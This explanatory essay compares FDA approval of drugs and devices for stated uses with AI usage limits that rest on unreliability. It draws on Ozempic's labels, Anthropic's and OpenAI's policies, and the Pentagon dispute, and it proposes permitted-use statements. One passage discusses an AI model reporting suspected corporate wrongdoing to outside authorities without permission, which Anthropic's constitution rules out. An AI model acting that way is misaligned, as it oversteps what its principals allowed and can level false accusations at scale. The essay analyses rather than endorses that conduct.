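# AI use limits that rest on unreliability: setting, monitoring and lifting them on the model of drug and device approval

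## How drug and device law ties a product to a stated use

A reliability limit restricts the use of an AI system because current systems make too many errors at a task, or errors that are too serious. For example, a developer might let its model prepare personal tax returns only when a qualified person checks the result, citing the model's mistakes. Models improve, sometimes within months, so a limit can remain in place after the reason for it is gone. Somebody has to decide how much evidence justifies relaxing it and what to do if the errors return.

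The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made roughly this kind of decision about medicines since 1962 and about medical devices since 1976. It decides which drugs and devices companies may sell in the United States, and it approves them for particular uses. A company that sells a diabetes drug and also wants to sell it for kidney disease must submit evidence about kidney disease.

In *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, a page for patients, the FDA explains that a company must show a drug to be "safe and effective for its intended uses". Safe here means that the benefits outweigh the risks for the use in question, even if the drug has side effects. Hair loss and constant nausea may be acceptable in a drug that shrinks a tumour but not in one that relieves a headache. Approving a drug without naming a use would therefore make little sense, because there would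 be no specific benefit to weigh against the risks.

### Reading a label

A product's labelling is the official text that accompanies it. For prescription drugs, a federal regulation sets the order and content of that text, including the wording of some sentences. Ozempic, Novo Nordisk's brand of the injected drug semaglutide, is a convenient example because its label has changed a good deal since it was first approved in 2017.

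The central term is *indication*, meaning the condition, patients and purpose for which FDA has approved a product. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Ozempic, the summary at the head of the label, lists three indications in its revision of May 2026. One is to improve blood sugar control in adults with type 2 diabetes, as an adjunct to diet and exercise. This indication excludes children and people with type 1 diabetes, and "adjunct" means that the drug is used alongside diet and exercise, not in place of them. The other two are also for adults with type 2 diabetes: to reduce the risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death in those with established cardiovascular disease, and to reduce the risk of kidney decline, kidney failure and cardiovascular death in those with chronic kidney disease. None of the three is for weight loss, which is what many people know the drug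 for.

The US federal rule on the content of drug labels, *21 CFR § 201.57* (2017), requires substantial evidence of effectiveness for every listed indication. It also forbids manufacturers to suggest other uses elsewhere in the label.

*Intended use* is broader than an indication. It is the general purpose of a product, which FDA judges from the maker's claims and other evidence, and it determines whether the agency has authority over the product. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products* contrasts software that schedules a clinic's patients, which Congress has excluded from the definition of a medical device, with software that analyses MRI images to detect a stroke, which is a device because its maker intends it for diagnosis. An indication then narrows the intended use to particular patients and conditions.

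The rest of the label describes when the approved use is dangerous or doubtful. A *contraindication* is a situation in which nobody should use the drug, because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. Ozempic is contraindicated for people who have had a serious allergic reaction to it, people with a personal or family history of medullary thyroid carcinoma (a rare thyroid cancer), and people with an inherited syndrome that predisposes them to that cancer. A *boxed warning* is one that FDA requires a maker to print in a box at the top of the label, usually about a risk of death or serious injury. Ozempic's boxed warning is about the same cancer. Semaglutide caused thyroid tumours in mice and rats, and nobody has established whether it does so in humans.

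Those thyroid entries are slightly at odds with the regulation, which limits contraindications to known hazards and excludes theoretical ones. FDA evidently considered the animal finding strong enough to keep the drug from people already at high risk of this cancer, but not from everyone else.

Many risks lead only to an ordinary warning. In a two-year trial, complications of diabetic eye disease occurred in 3.0% of patients on Ozempic and 1.8% of patients on placebo. Among patients who already had the eye disease, the figures were 8.2% and 5.2%. Under the label, doctors should monitor patients in that group, but the drug is not off limits to them.

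A *limitation of use* falls between a warning and a contraindication. It appears beside the indication and discourages use in some situation. FDA's *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling* (2018), a draft guidance for drug companies, reserves it for cases where the agency's reviewers have a reasonable concern or uncertainty about the balance of risk and benefit but too little evidence for a contraindication. A lack of data about a group of patients does not normally qualify unless there is also some reason for concern.

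Ozempic's first label, which appears in FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* of December 2017, had a single indication, blood sugar control, and three limitations of use. They rested on quite different grounds:

- Doctors should not make Ozempic the first drug they try after diet and exercise fail, because the relevance of the rodent tumours to humans was uncertain.
- Nobody had studied it in patients with a history of pancreatitis, so doctors should consider other drugs for them. There was some ground for worry here: in the blood sugar trials, reviewers confirmed acute pancreatitis in 7 patients on Ozempic and 3 on comparison treatments.
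- It was not for type 1 diabetes or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), because it would not work there.

More evidence could remove the first two. The third is based on how the drug works, so more trials of the same drug would be unlikely to remove it.

Ozempic's 2017 label also warned that no study had conclusively shown that the drug reduced the risk of heart attack and stroke, though the label described a cardiovascular trial. Reducing that risk is now an indication. By January 2025, when FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Ozempic gained the kidney indication and a description of a kidney trial, all three limitations of use had been removed and the maximum weekly dose had doubled from 1 mg to 2 mg. The molecule, semaglutide, had not changed, and the boxed warning about thyroid tumours remained.

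Device makers use much the same terms as drug makers. FDA's *Device Labeling Guidance* paraphrases the drug rules on indications, contraindications and warnings so that doctors do not have to learn two sets.

### What Congress added in 1962 and 1976

For a long time, drug law was much less strict. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The company could also start selling the drug if FDA did not act within 60 days, according to the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

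The change came after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, left thousands of children with missing or shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it in the United States because the company's safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical. The company had still given the drug to 1,200 American physicians, and 17 births of deformed infants in the United States were linked to it. Both houses of Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962.

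The amendments required makers to prove effectiveness through adequate and well-controlled clinical studies. They gave FDA 180 days to decide and barred any sale before approval, so a company could no longer treat the agency's silence as permission. They also ordered FDA to re-examine the drugs it had cleared on safety alone between 1938 and 1962. The main addition was a test of effectiveness, even though thalidomide was a failure of safety. This was partly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and extravagant advertising since 1959, and the thalidomide scandal brought the votes needed to pass the amendments.

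The introduction to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann, describes the amendments as requiring substantial evidence of efficacy "for the marketed indication". A company therefore had to prove that a drug worked for the specific use it was sold for.

Congress passed a law for medical devices in 1976. A government committee led by the cardiologist Theodore Cooper had recommended a separate device law with categories based on risk, and reports of injuries from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, added to the pressure on Congress. *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026), written by the director of FDA's device centre, gives the law's aim as a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness.

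The 1976 law sorted devices into three classes by how much regulation they need, from class I (the lowest risk) to class III (the highest). It also required companies to report injuries after sale and let FDA ban a device. FDA can move a type of device to another class based on new information, as the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) notes, so the amount of scrutiny can change with the evidence.

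### The routes to market

A maker reaches the market by one of several routes, and what it has to show differs a great deal between them. These are the main ones:

| Route | Products | What the maker must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug application | New drugs | Safety, and substantial evidence of effectiveness for each indication | Ozempic |
| 510(k) clearance | Most class II devices | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market with the same intended use | Software that flags suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist |
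| De Novo | Novel devices of low to moderate risk | That the controls for class I or II suffice for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in images of the eye |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks | Guardian Connect, a continuous glucose monitor |

The 510(k) route is named after a section of the 1938 act. It is the least demanding of the device routes described here, because the maker argues that its product resembles an older one and often does not have to demonstrate anew that it benefits patients. Pew Charitable Trusts cite a study in which most of the AI devices that FDA had reviewed came through this route, although the count was uncertain because makers did not have to identify their products as AI.

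The stated use matters even here. Equivalence requires the same intended use, so a maker cannot claim that a new device is equivalent to an older one that served a different purpose.

Under the 1976 scheme, a device with no predecessor went automatically into class III, however harmless it was. According to FDA's *A History of Medical Device Regulation & Oversight in the United States*, Congress created the De Novo pathway in 1997 as a way out of class III for such devices, and in 2012 it let makers apply without first filing a 510(k) submission.

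### Selling a product and practising medicine

These rules bind the companies that make drugs and devices, but they do not bind doctors in the same way. Once a drug is on the market for one condition, a doctor may prescribe it for another, or at a dose or for an age group that the label does not cover. This common practice is called *off-label use*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, FDA regulates the drug as a product and traditionally has not regulated the practice of medicine.

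States regulate doctors, and Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* quotes the Federation of State Medical Boards on this point. For devices, Congress has written the boundary between regulating products and regulating doctors into statute. *Practice of medicine*, a section of the United States Code (2024), says that the food and drug act does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device "for any condition or disease" within a legitimate relationship with a patient.

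A doctor may lawfully choose a use that FDA has not approved, but the manufacturer may not promote the product for that use. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024) notes that American law treats such marketing as fraud.

FDA still has some influence over how doctors prescribe. If doctors commonly prescribe a drug for an unapproved use that carries a significant risk, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the agency require a specific warning about that use. If many people believe a drug works for a certain use but most of the evidence suggests it doesn't, FDA can require a statement on the label that evidence of safety or effectiveness for that use is lacking. Both requirements inform doctors but don't stop them from prescribing the drug for those uses.

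A dispute over electric shock devices tested the boundary between regulating a product and regulating medical practice. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a Massachusetts school for people with severe disabilities, used the devices to stop residents from injuring themselves or attacking others. FDA banned the devices for that purpose but not for other uses. The centre argued that the ban "limits and interferes" with the practice of medicine, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2022). A federal appeals court agreed. It ruled that banning one use of a device that stays legal for others amounts to regulating medical practice, according to FDA Law Blog's *Doctoring the Law*.

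Congress overturned that result in 2022. FDA may now ban a device for one or more intended uses. The device then no longer counts as legally marketed for those uses, so the protection for doctors doesn't cover them. Congress drew the line between product and practice and can therefore change it. In ordinary cases the line still holds. FDA oversees what the company sells and claims, while the doctor answers to a state board, and perhaps to a court, for what happens to the patient.

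AI developers publish usage policies, which look something like drug labels. They set out what customers may and may not do with a model, and some of their limits depend on how well the system performs, such as a requirement that a qualified person review its work on matters where mistakes have serious consequences. But a drug label adds uses one at a time, whereas a usage policy usually rules out particular uses of a system that will attempt almost anything. FDA has also had to consider such general-purpose systems in medicine. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing for its advisers, observes that developers of foundation models (large models that other companies adapt to many tasks) do not generally intend them as medical devices, and that the same kind of error may need stricter controls in one application than in another. It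 adds that FDA staff may struggle to decide which requirements apply to a product when its intended use is vague.

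## Sorting limits that rest on unreliability from limits that rest on values

One Anthropic policy forbids customers to use its AI model, Claude, for writing malware or for erotic chats. It also forbids them to let Claude prepare someone's tax return unless a qualified person reviews the result. Only the tax rule looks like one a better model could make unnecessary. Ozempic's first label had a similar mixture of restrictions, but readers could see the reason for each. AI developers often give no reason, so readers have to infer it.

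### A test for sorting limits

Suppose an AI system's errors at a task were no more frequent or serious than the best human's. Would the limit on its use still be worth having?

The tax rule exists to catch mistakes, so it is a reliability limit. It would mostly be unnecessary if the model made none, just as people who hire an excellent tax preparer rarely pay a second one to check the return. The ban on erotic chats is a *values limit* because it would stand even if the model never made mistakes.

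We compare the system with the best human because ordinary human performance can be very bad. Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to detect fraud in claims for unemployment benefits. According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, the people who worked with MiDAS still had a false fraud claim rate of about 44%. Somebody who objects to a system that does no better than that may only be objecting to the errors. The comparison with the best human is only for sorting limits, and how good a system must be before a limit is lifted is a separate question.

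Some limits would still make sense if the system were as reliable as the best human, but would be pointless if it never failed. Factories put guards on presses that skilled people operate, because skilled people make mistakes too. Such a limit still rests on the risk of error, and removing it requires much stronger evidence.

Sometimes people want a limit even though the machine is already better. Huq (2020) gives an example in *A Right to a Human Decision*. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer defective pipes. Unless residents disbelieved the figures, greater accuracy would not have changed their minds.

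When the answer to the test is yes, two more questions help to explain why. One is whether the limit rests on law, or on the need for a person who answers for the result. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. That right does not depend on how accurate the processing is. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that an algorithm's risk score could not be the determinative factor in deciding whether to supervise an offender in the community, and a more accurate score would not satisfy that ruling. But a legislature can change a law, and a company can accept liability for its product's mistakes, so a limit of this sort may end even if the model does not change.

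The other question is whether the limit would tighten as models become more capable. A model that writes malware well is more dangerous than one that writes it badly, so progress strengthens the case for the malware ban even as it weakens the case for reviewing tax returns. The ban is a *misuse limit*, meant to stop people from doing harm with a capable system. Misuse limits also depend on a different kind of evidence. Anthropic lets security and biology researchers apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and the decision depends on who the applicant is and what the work is for.

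Scholars disagree about how many limits on decisions about people would survive the test. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the lack of individual consideration or reasoned judgment, and harmful effects on society at large. He concluded that none of them supports a general right, and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He would still keep machines away from ethical or morally charged judgments. Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more sceptical. They argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be. Their argument would support a reliability limit if algorithms could become ready, and a more permanent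 limit if they never will be.

### Anthropic's statement of February 2026

In early 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, would contract only with AI companies that agreed to "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The administration responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk" and blacklisting it from federal contracting, as Toh and Mullins describe in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026).

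Amodei objects that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". He points out that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful AI system could assemble them into a comprehensive picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Fewer errors would make that picture more accurate and the surveillance more intrusive. The refusal therefore rests on values, and greater capability is a reason to tighten it.

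This limit resembles a misuse limit in that respect, but checking the customer's identity would not help. Anthropic knew who the customer was and supported the same government's lawful foreign intelligence work. It objected to this particular use even when a legitimate authority acted within current law.

Fully autonomous weapons select and engage targets with no human involved. Amodei argues that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that supplying them would put American troops and civilians at risk. He does not call the weapons wrong in themselves, and says they may prove critical to national defence. He says Anthropic offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department did not accept.

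On its own, that argument would make the refusal a clear reliability limit. But he adds that without proper oversight the weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgment of professional troops, and that they need guardrails that "don't exist today".

A better model would remove only some of the grounds for this limit. If a system identified targets as well as the best soldier, the main objection would disappear. The objection about judgment would partly disappear too, since testers could measure whether a system holds fire when someone surrenders. The concerns about oversight and guardrails could remain, because these consist largely of people and procedures around the weapon, which a government might fail to provide however good the model became.

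Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, which is a concern about error, and that their opacity and unpredictability would make it difficult to hold operators or developers accountable. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) connects a threat to democracy with whether a person remains in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. If that person's purpose is to protect democracy, a weapon that always hit its intended target would not replace them.

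Some philosophers doubt that any such objection can hold in principle. Jack Madock considers theories on which autonomous weapons are impermissible because they lack something morally relevant, such as the capacity to act for reasons, respect for the people they target, or someone who bears responsibility. He argues that these theories cannot be correct, because a war without loss of life must be permissible and autonomous weapons could in theory make one possible. This is an argument against an absolute ban, but it doesn't show that the lack of a responsible person is morally irrelevant in an ordinary war, where people die.

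The claim about reliability itself is also too broad, because it covers every autonomous weapon at once. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on military ethics, argues that a system can only be called reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user. Its example is the anti-radiation missile, which locks onto the strongest radio source in front of it and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. The missile behaves very predictably, but it is a poor choice where both kinds of transmitter are present, and whoever fires it there is to blame for a civilian hit.

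By the same reasoning, a system might be fit to clear an isolated enemy trench during a fixed period but not to operate in a town. A reliability limit on autonomous weapons should therefore be divided into narrower limits as evidence about particular missions comes in. The ban on mass surveillance does not need to be divided, because it never depended on performance.

### The two companies' policies

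The dispute concerned one unusual customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone else. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks changes in the company's terms. Anthropic divides the main rules into universal prohibitions, which apply to all users and uses, and requirements for high-risk uses, which allow a use under certain conditions.

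The universal prohibitions cover malware, biological weapons, election disinformation and sexually explicit content, and most of them are misuse or values limits. The prohibitions also bar ordinary customers from developing weapons of any kind, autonomous or not, although Anthropic may negotiate different terms with some governments. So a limit on weapons can be a misuse limit for the public and mainly a reliability limit for an army.

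The high-risk requirements apply to recommendations about individuals in eleven areas, among them law, medicine, credit, employment and public benefits, and to equipment that could injure someone. There are three main controls:

- *Qualified review.* A person with suitable training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one, must review a recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have authority to change it and remains responsible for its accuracy.
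- *Disclosure.* The person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, must learn that AI produced it.
- *Independent physical limits.* A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. It must stop or hold a safe state if the connection to the model fails. Limits on such things as speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that works independently of the model's output.

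Preparing a tax return for someone to sign or file falls under qualified review. If the system matched the best preparer, most of the reason for review would disappear. The reviewer's responsibility for the return would remain, but a company that guaranteed its product's work might be able to take that over.

Disclosure is closer to a values limit. Many patients would want to know that software chose their treatment even if it chose well, though knowing also gives them a reason to look for mistakes. The physical limits, like the guards on a factory press, would still make sense if the model were as careful as the best operator. They also protect against a lost connection or an attacker who manipulates the model.

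Anthropic's policy allows a customer to use Claude, with qualified review, to recommend the outcome of an asylum claim. It forbids anyone to use Claude to suggest a criminal sentence, or a decision to arrest or charge someone, even if a judge or prosecutor reviews every word. An error in an asylum case can be at least as grave as an error in sentencing, so if errors were the only concern, review should be enough in both cases or in neither. The policy probably reflects some other concern, perhaps a view about who may take away a person's liberty, but it gives no reason for the difference.

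OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are harder to sort because they have no separate category for high-risk uses. Customers may not build tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". As written, that limit rests on law. Even a model that passed every medical examination would have no licence, so the limit would stay until the law changed.

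OpenAI also forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as credit, housing, medicine and migration. This is much like Anthropic's review requirement in practice, but OpenAI lists it under the heading "Empower people", after a sentence about people's ability to make decisions about their own lives and communities. Anthropic presents its requirements as protection for individuals whose health, finances or legal rights are at stake. If OpenAI's concern is people's control over their own lives, a lower error rate would not obviously address it.

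Both companies restrict software that infers people's emotions, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's rule covers workplaces and schools, as does the ban in the EU's AI Act. EU lawmakers explain the ban in the act's preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems*. They cite limited reliability, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, as well as the systems' intrusiveness and the imbalance of power at work and in education. The ban therefore rests on both unreliability and values. A system that read employees' feelings correctly would remove the scientific objection but give their employer more power over them. The medical exception also suggests that unreliability is not the only reason for the ban, because a wrong reading could do a lot of harm in medicine.

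OpenAI's national security rules separate the grounds more clearly. The company published them on 8 July 2026, with an introduction in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), and has since added them to its usage policies. The full text, *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, distinguishes between uses for which AI is "not yet ready", uses for which it is not reliable enough, and uses inconsistent with human accountability. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance or the evasion of legal oversight, nor will it support high-stakes decisions or the use of force without appropriate human judgment.

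On the use of force, OpenAI's position is less restrictive than Amodei's statement. It requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of a system's use, including the type of target, the area and the duration, but not to decide on every action. OpenAI also wants this control to be real, and warns that reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it. Solove and Matsumi likewise find that people often perform badly when they review algorithms. A review requirement can therefore fail, whether its purpose is to catch errors or to keep somebody answerable.

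OpenAI's contract with the Department of War has a narrower clause. According to the text reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, the department may not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Taken alone, the clause depends on law and policy, and the department writes some of that policy. Human Rights Watch reports that a department memo of January 2026 apparently removed a requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. If so, the clause could loosen without new evidence about the model. OpenAI says its July principles also apply to the contract, and those would still require human judgment.

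The table sorts nine limits, including a rule about Claude's own conduct that the next subsection explains.

| Limit | Still worth having if the system matched the best human? | Role of law or accountability | Effect of greater capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified review of tax returns (Anthropic) | Mostly no | The reviewer answers for the return | Loosens it, if errors fall | Reliability, with some accountability |
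| Speed, force and dose limits outside the model's control (Anthropic) | Yes, though not if nothing ever failed | Safety law applies separately | Little | Reliability, with a very high bar |
| Licensed professional involved in tailored advice (OpenAI) | Yes, while the licensing rules last | Decisive | None until the law changes | Law |
| No suggested decisions in criminal justice (Anthropic) | Disputed | Probably large | Unclear | Hard case, with no stated reason |
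| No inference of emotions at work or school (OpenAI) | Probably yes | The EU also bans it | Weakens one ground and strengthens another | Mixed reliability and values |
| No mass domestic surveillance (OpenAI) | Yes | Current law may permit some of it | Tightens it | Values |
| No use of force without human judgment (OpenAI) | Yes, in part | Large | Could go either way | Mixed reliability and accountability |
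| No malware (Anthropic) | Yes | Often illegal anyway | Tightens it | Misuse |
| No unauthorised whistleblowing by Claude (Anthropic's constitution, January 2026) | In part | No settled practice for such reports | Loosens it, if judgment improves | Mostly reliability |

Improvements in AI could weaken or strengthen the case for human control. Better target recognition weakens one argument for it, but OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* also says that more capable systems require stronger oversight. Capability and reliability are different, and a new model may make fewer mistakes at an old task while customers give it larger tasks.

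### Limits on the model's own conduct

Developers set rules for customers in usage policies, and they also train limits into the model so that it declines certain tasks whatever the customer wants. Anthropic sets out many of these limits in a document it calls Claude's constitution, which it uses directly in training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the version released in January 2026 included hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. That ban is a misuse limit, and it becomes more important as the model's performance improves.

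The same version dealt with whistleblowing. Claude might come across evidence of serious wrongdoing while working for a company, and could in principle report it to an outside authority without permission. Anthropic told Claude to rule this out for now, partly because Claude's judgment was not yet good enough. Anthropic also said that mistakes could do serious harm and that society had not set up support for whistleblowing by AI systems.

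The comparison with the best human works quite well here. Many people would approve of an experienced accountant who found clear evidence of fraud, couldn't get the firm to act and went to the authorities. If Claude's judgment were as good as that accountant's, Anthropic's main reason for the limit would be gone. Support for reports from AI systems would still be lacking, since an agency that receives one needs some way to question the source and check the facts.

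Claude needs to be more reliable than a single accountant because it works at a much larger scale. It has an enormous number of conversations, and serious fraud is presumably rare among them, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false accusations than true ones. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so where an accountant who misreads a certain kind of transaction accuses one client, Claude might accuse every client who makes that kind of transaction.

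A reliability limit on conduct is also harder to test than one on tax returns, which usually have a correct answer. To test judgment about whistleblowing, researchers would have to stage realistic cases, agree on what a good person would do in each, and make sure that the model didn't recognise them as tests.

### Pretexts and acceptable error rates

One objection to the distinction is that companies can use unreliability as a pretext. A company that dislikes a use may prefer to call the technology immature, because that sounds less like a moral lecture to the customer. When the technology improves, the company can find another fault with it.

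In the weapons dispute, emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary for research and engineering, became public through one of Anthropic's lawsuits. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei held consistently to the same two limits in private. That shows the limits were sincere, but it is weaker evidence of the reason for them. The offer of joint research is better evidence that the weapons limit rests on unreliability, because a company that wanted to keep AI out of autonomous weapons forever would have little reason to help make them reliable. Still, the statement contains no error rate, test or type of mission that would change Anthropic's answer, so the department could not have known what it had to demonstrate.

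Someone who imposes a reliability limit should be able to describe evidence that would lift it, even if only as a kind of study and a rough standard. If they can't think of any result that would change their mind, the limit probably rests on values, and they should defend it on those grounds. A pretext is easier to spot if the company has committed to a standard in advance. The company can still set a standard so high that no system will meet it, but outsiders can then see the standard and argue about it.

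The other objection, that the acceptable error rate is itself a values judgment, is correct. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2022) gives the example of a dermatologist who is right about 90% of the time on whether a mole is cancerous. A false alarm is much better for the patient than a missed cancer, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors divide between the two, which matters most. The same is true of the tax example. Two systems might get the same number of returns wrong, one by overlooking deductions so that clients overpay slightly and the other by inventing deductions so that clients face penalties, and statistics alone can't determine which is worse.

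Anthropic has already made a judgment of this kind in its policy, which waives human review, where the law allows, for certain decisions wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. Wrongful payments are also errors, and insurers or taxpayers pay for them, but the company evidently considers them less serious than wrongful refusals.

Limits that rest on unreliability still differ from limits that rest on values, even though both involve value judgments. The FDA makes a value judgment when it decides which side effects a drug's benefits justify, and the company must then produce evidence that the drug meets that standard. Similarly, values determine how reliable an AI system must be, and evidence shows whether it is reliable enough. Findings about errors have no bearing on a limit that rests on values.

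The objection is stronger where people can't agree on what counts as an error. Huq argues that machines should not make a decision when there is no workable quantity for them to predict, as when employees are evaluated without a good measure of job performance. Sentencing may be similar. Judges and the public disagree about the right sentence for the same crime, so a claim that a system errs no more often than the best judge has no clear meaning. Until people settle on a measure, a limit on such a use can't function as a reliability limit, even if its author calls it one.

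Answering both objections requires stating the reason for a limit and the evidence that would lift it. The stated reason should specify which errors matter and how much, so that others can dispute the weighting. When a limit rests on mixed grounds, each ground needs its own entry, because good results on one don't resolve another. For the tax rule, the reason might be that the model makes mistakes that cost clients money or expose them to penalties. The evidence might be a comparison with paid preparers on the same kind of return, along with an arrangement for who pays when the system is wrong. Lifting a limit on autonomous weapons would require results for a specified mission and, separately, proof that the oversight and guardrails now missing were in place.

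In its national security principles, OpenAI ties its refusals to its current understanding of the technology's capabilities, risks and safeguards, and expects to change how it applies the principles as new evidence emerges. It does not say what evidence would be enough to lift a refusal, or which refusals would remain regardless of the evidence.

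## Writing down what an AI system may be used for

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any tax return Claude prepares, whether it is for an office worker with one salary or a landlord with property in three countries. If the company decided Claude had become good enough at tax and deleted the rule, both would lose the review at the same time, even if Claude still prepared the landlord's return badly. The FDA avoids this problem with drugs by approving them one indication at a time.

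The AI counterpart of an indication is a *permitted-use statement*. It describes the task, users, people affected, degree of autonomy and conditions for which somebody has shown a system to be fit. A full statement has nine parts:

- *Task*: what the system does, and where the task begins and ends.
- *Users*: who operates it, and how much they know about the subject.
- *People affected*: whose money, health or rights depend on the result. They are often not the users.
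- *Degree of autonomy*: whether the system informs, recommends or acts.
- *Required human role*: who must check or decide something, and at what point.
- *Exclusions*: cases that the system must refuse or pass to someone else.
- *Known failures*: errors that it still makes on permitted cases.
- *Deployed configuration*: the model version together with its instructions, tools and safeguards, as users meet it.
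- *Expiry date*: when the permission ends unless someone renews it.

The last two matter more for software than for drugs, because a developer can replace a model overnight, while a drug such as semaglutide remains the same molecule.

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI system that prepares simple personal tax returns in the United States without a qualified reviewer. The customer uploads documents, answers questions and receives a finished return to approve. "Simple" could mean that the return is short, that the customer has a low income or that the customer has no unusual circumstances, and nobody can test the system properly until the company decides which.

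### UpDoc's indication

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. FDA cleared it for a narrow purpose on 23 December 2025, through the 510(k) route. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc gives patients instructions about their insulin "based on a healthcare provider-specified treatment plan". The provider chooses the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the blood sugar targets. Patients type or speak their blood sugar, meals and symptoms, and the software works out the next instruction from the provider's settings. UpDoc requires a prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

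That is already most of a permitted-use statement, because a reader can learn from it what the product does, which patients it is for, who controls the dose and who must not use it.

The summary gives less information about the technology. FDA found UpDoc substantially equivalent to the d-Nav System, an older product with the same intended use, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. The summary's entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable". The company instead submitted software documentation and studies of whether patients and providers could use the product safely. FDA also authorised a plan for later changes, such as adding Spanish or new brands of insulin. The plan requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, meaning the same readings and settings always produce the same dose.

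The summary never uses the term "language model", although it lists a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" among the components. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that UpDoc was the first cleared software device to use large language models with patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, compares the summary with a patent and concludes that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed clinical algorithm sets the dose. But in September a spokesperson for FDA's parent department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

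The company and the spokesperson may be using different definitions. FDA staff wrote in their 2024 briefing that a device counts as generative when generative AI is integral to its output or functionality. If the language model only collects readings and passes on instructions, an official could reasonably say it isn't integral, though a patient who manages insulin by talking to the agent might disagree.

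The clearance is therefore good evidence that a product built on a language model can have a narrow indication, but not that FDA considers a language model fit to choose an insulin dose, because the model doesn't appear to choose one. The model could still cause a wrong dose. If the agent records "180" when the patient says "80", even a faultless calculator will work from the wrong number. A permitted-use statement should name the language model and describe its job, so that testers know to look for this kind of error.

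### How independently the system acts

On 18 August 2026 FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper includes a way of describing autonomy, but it has no legal force. According to FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and sets no expectations about evidence. It also leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses. The agency took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

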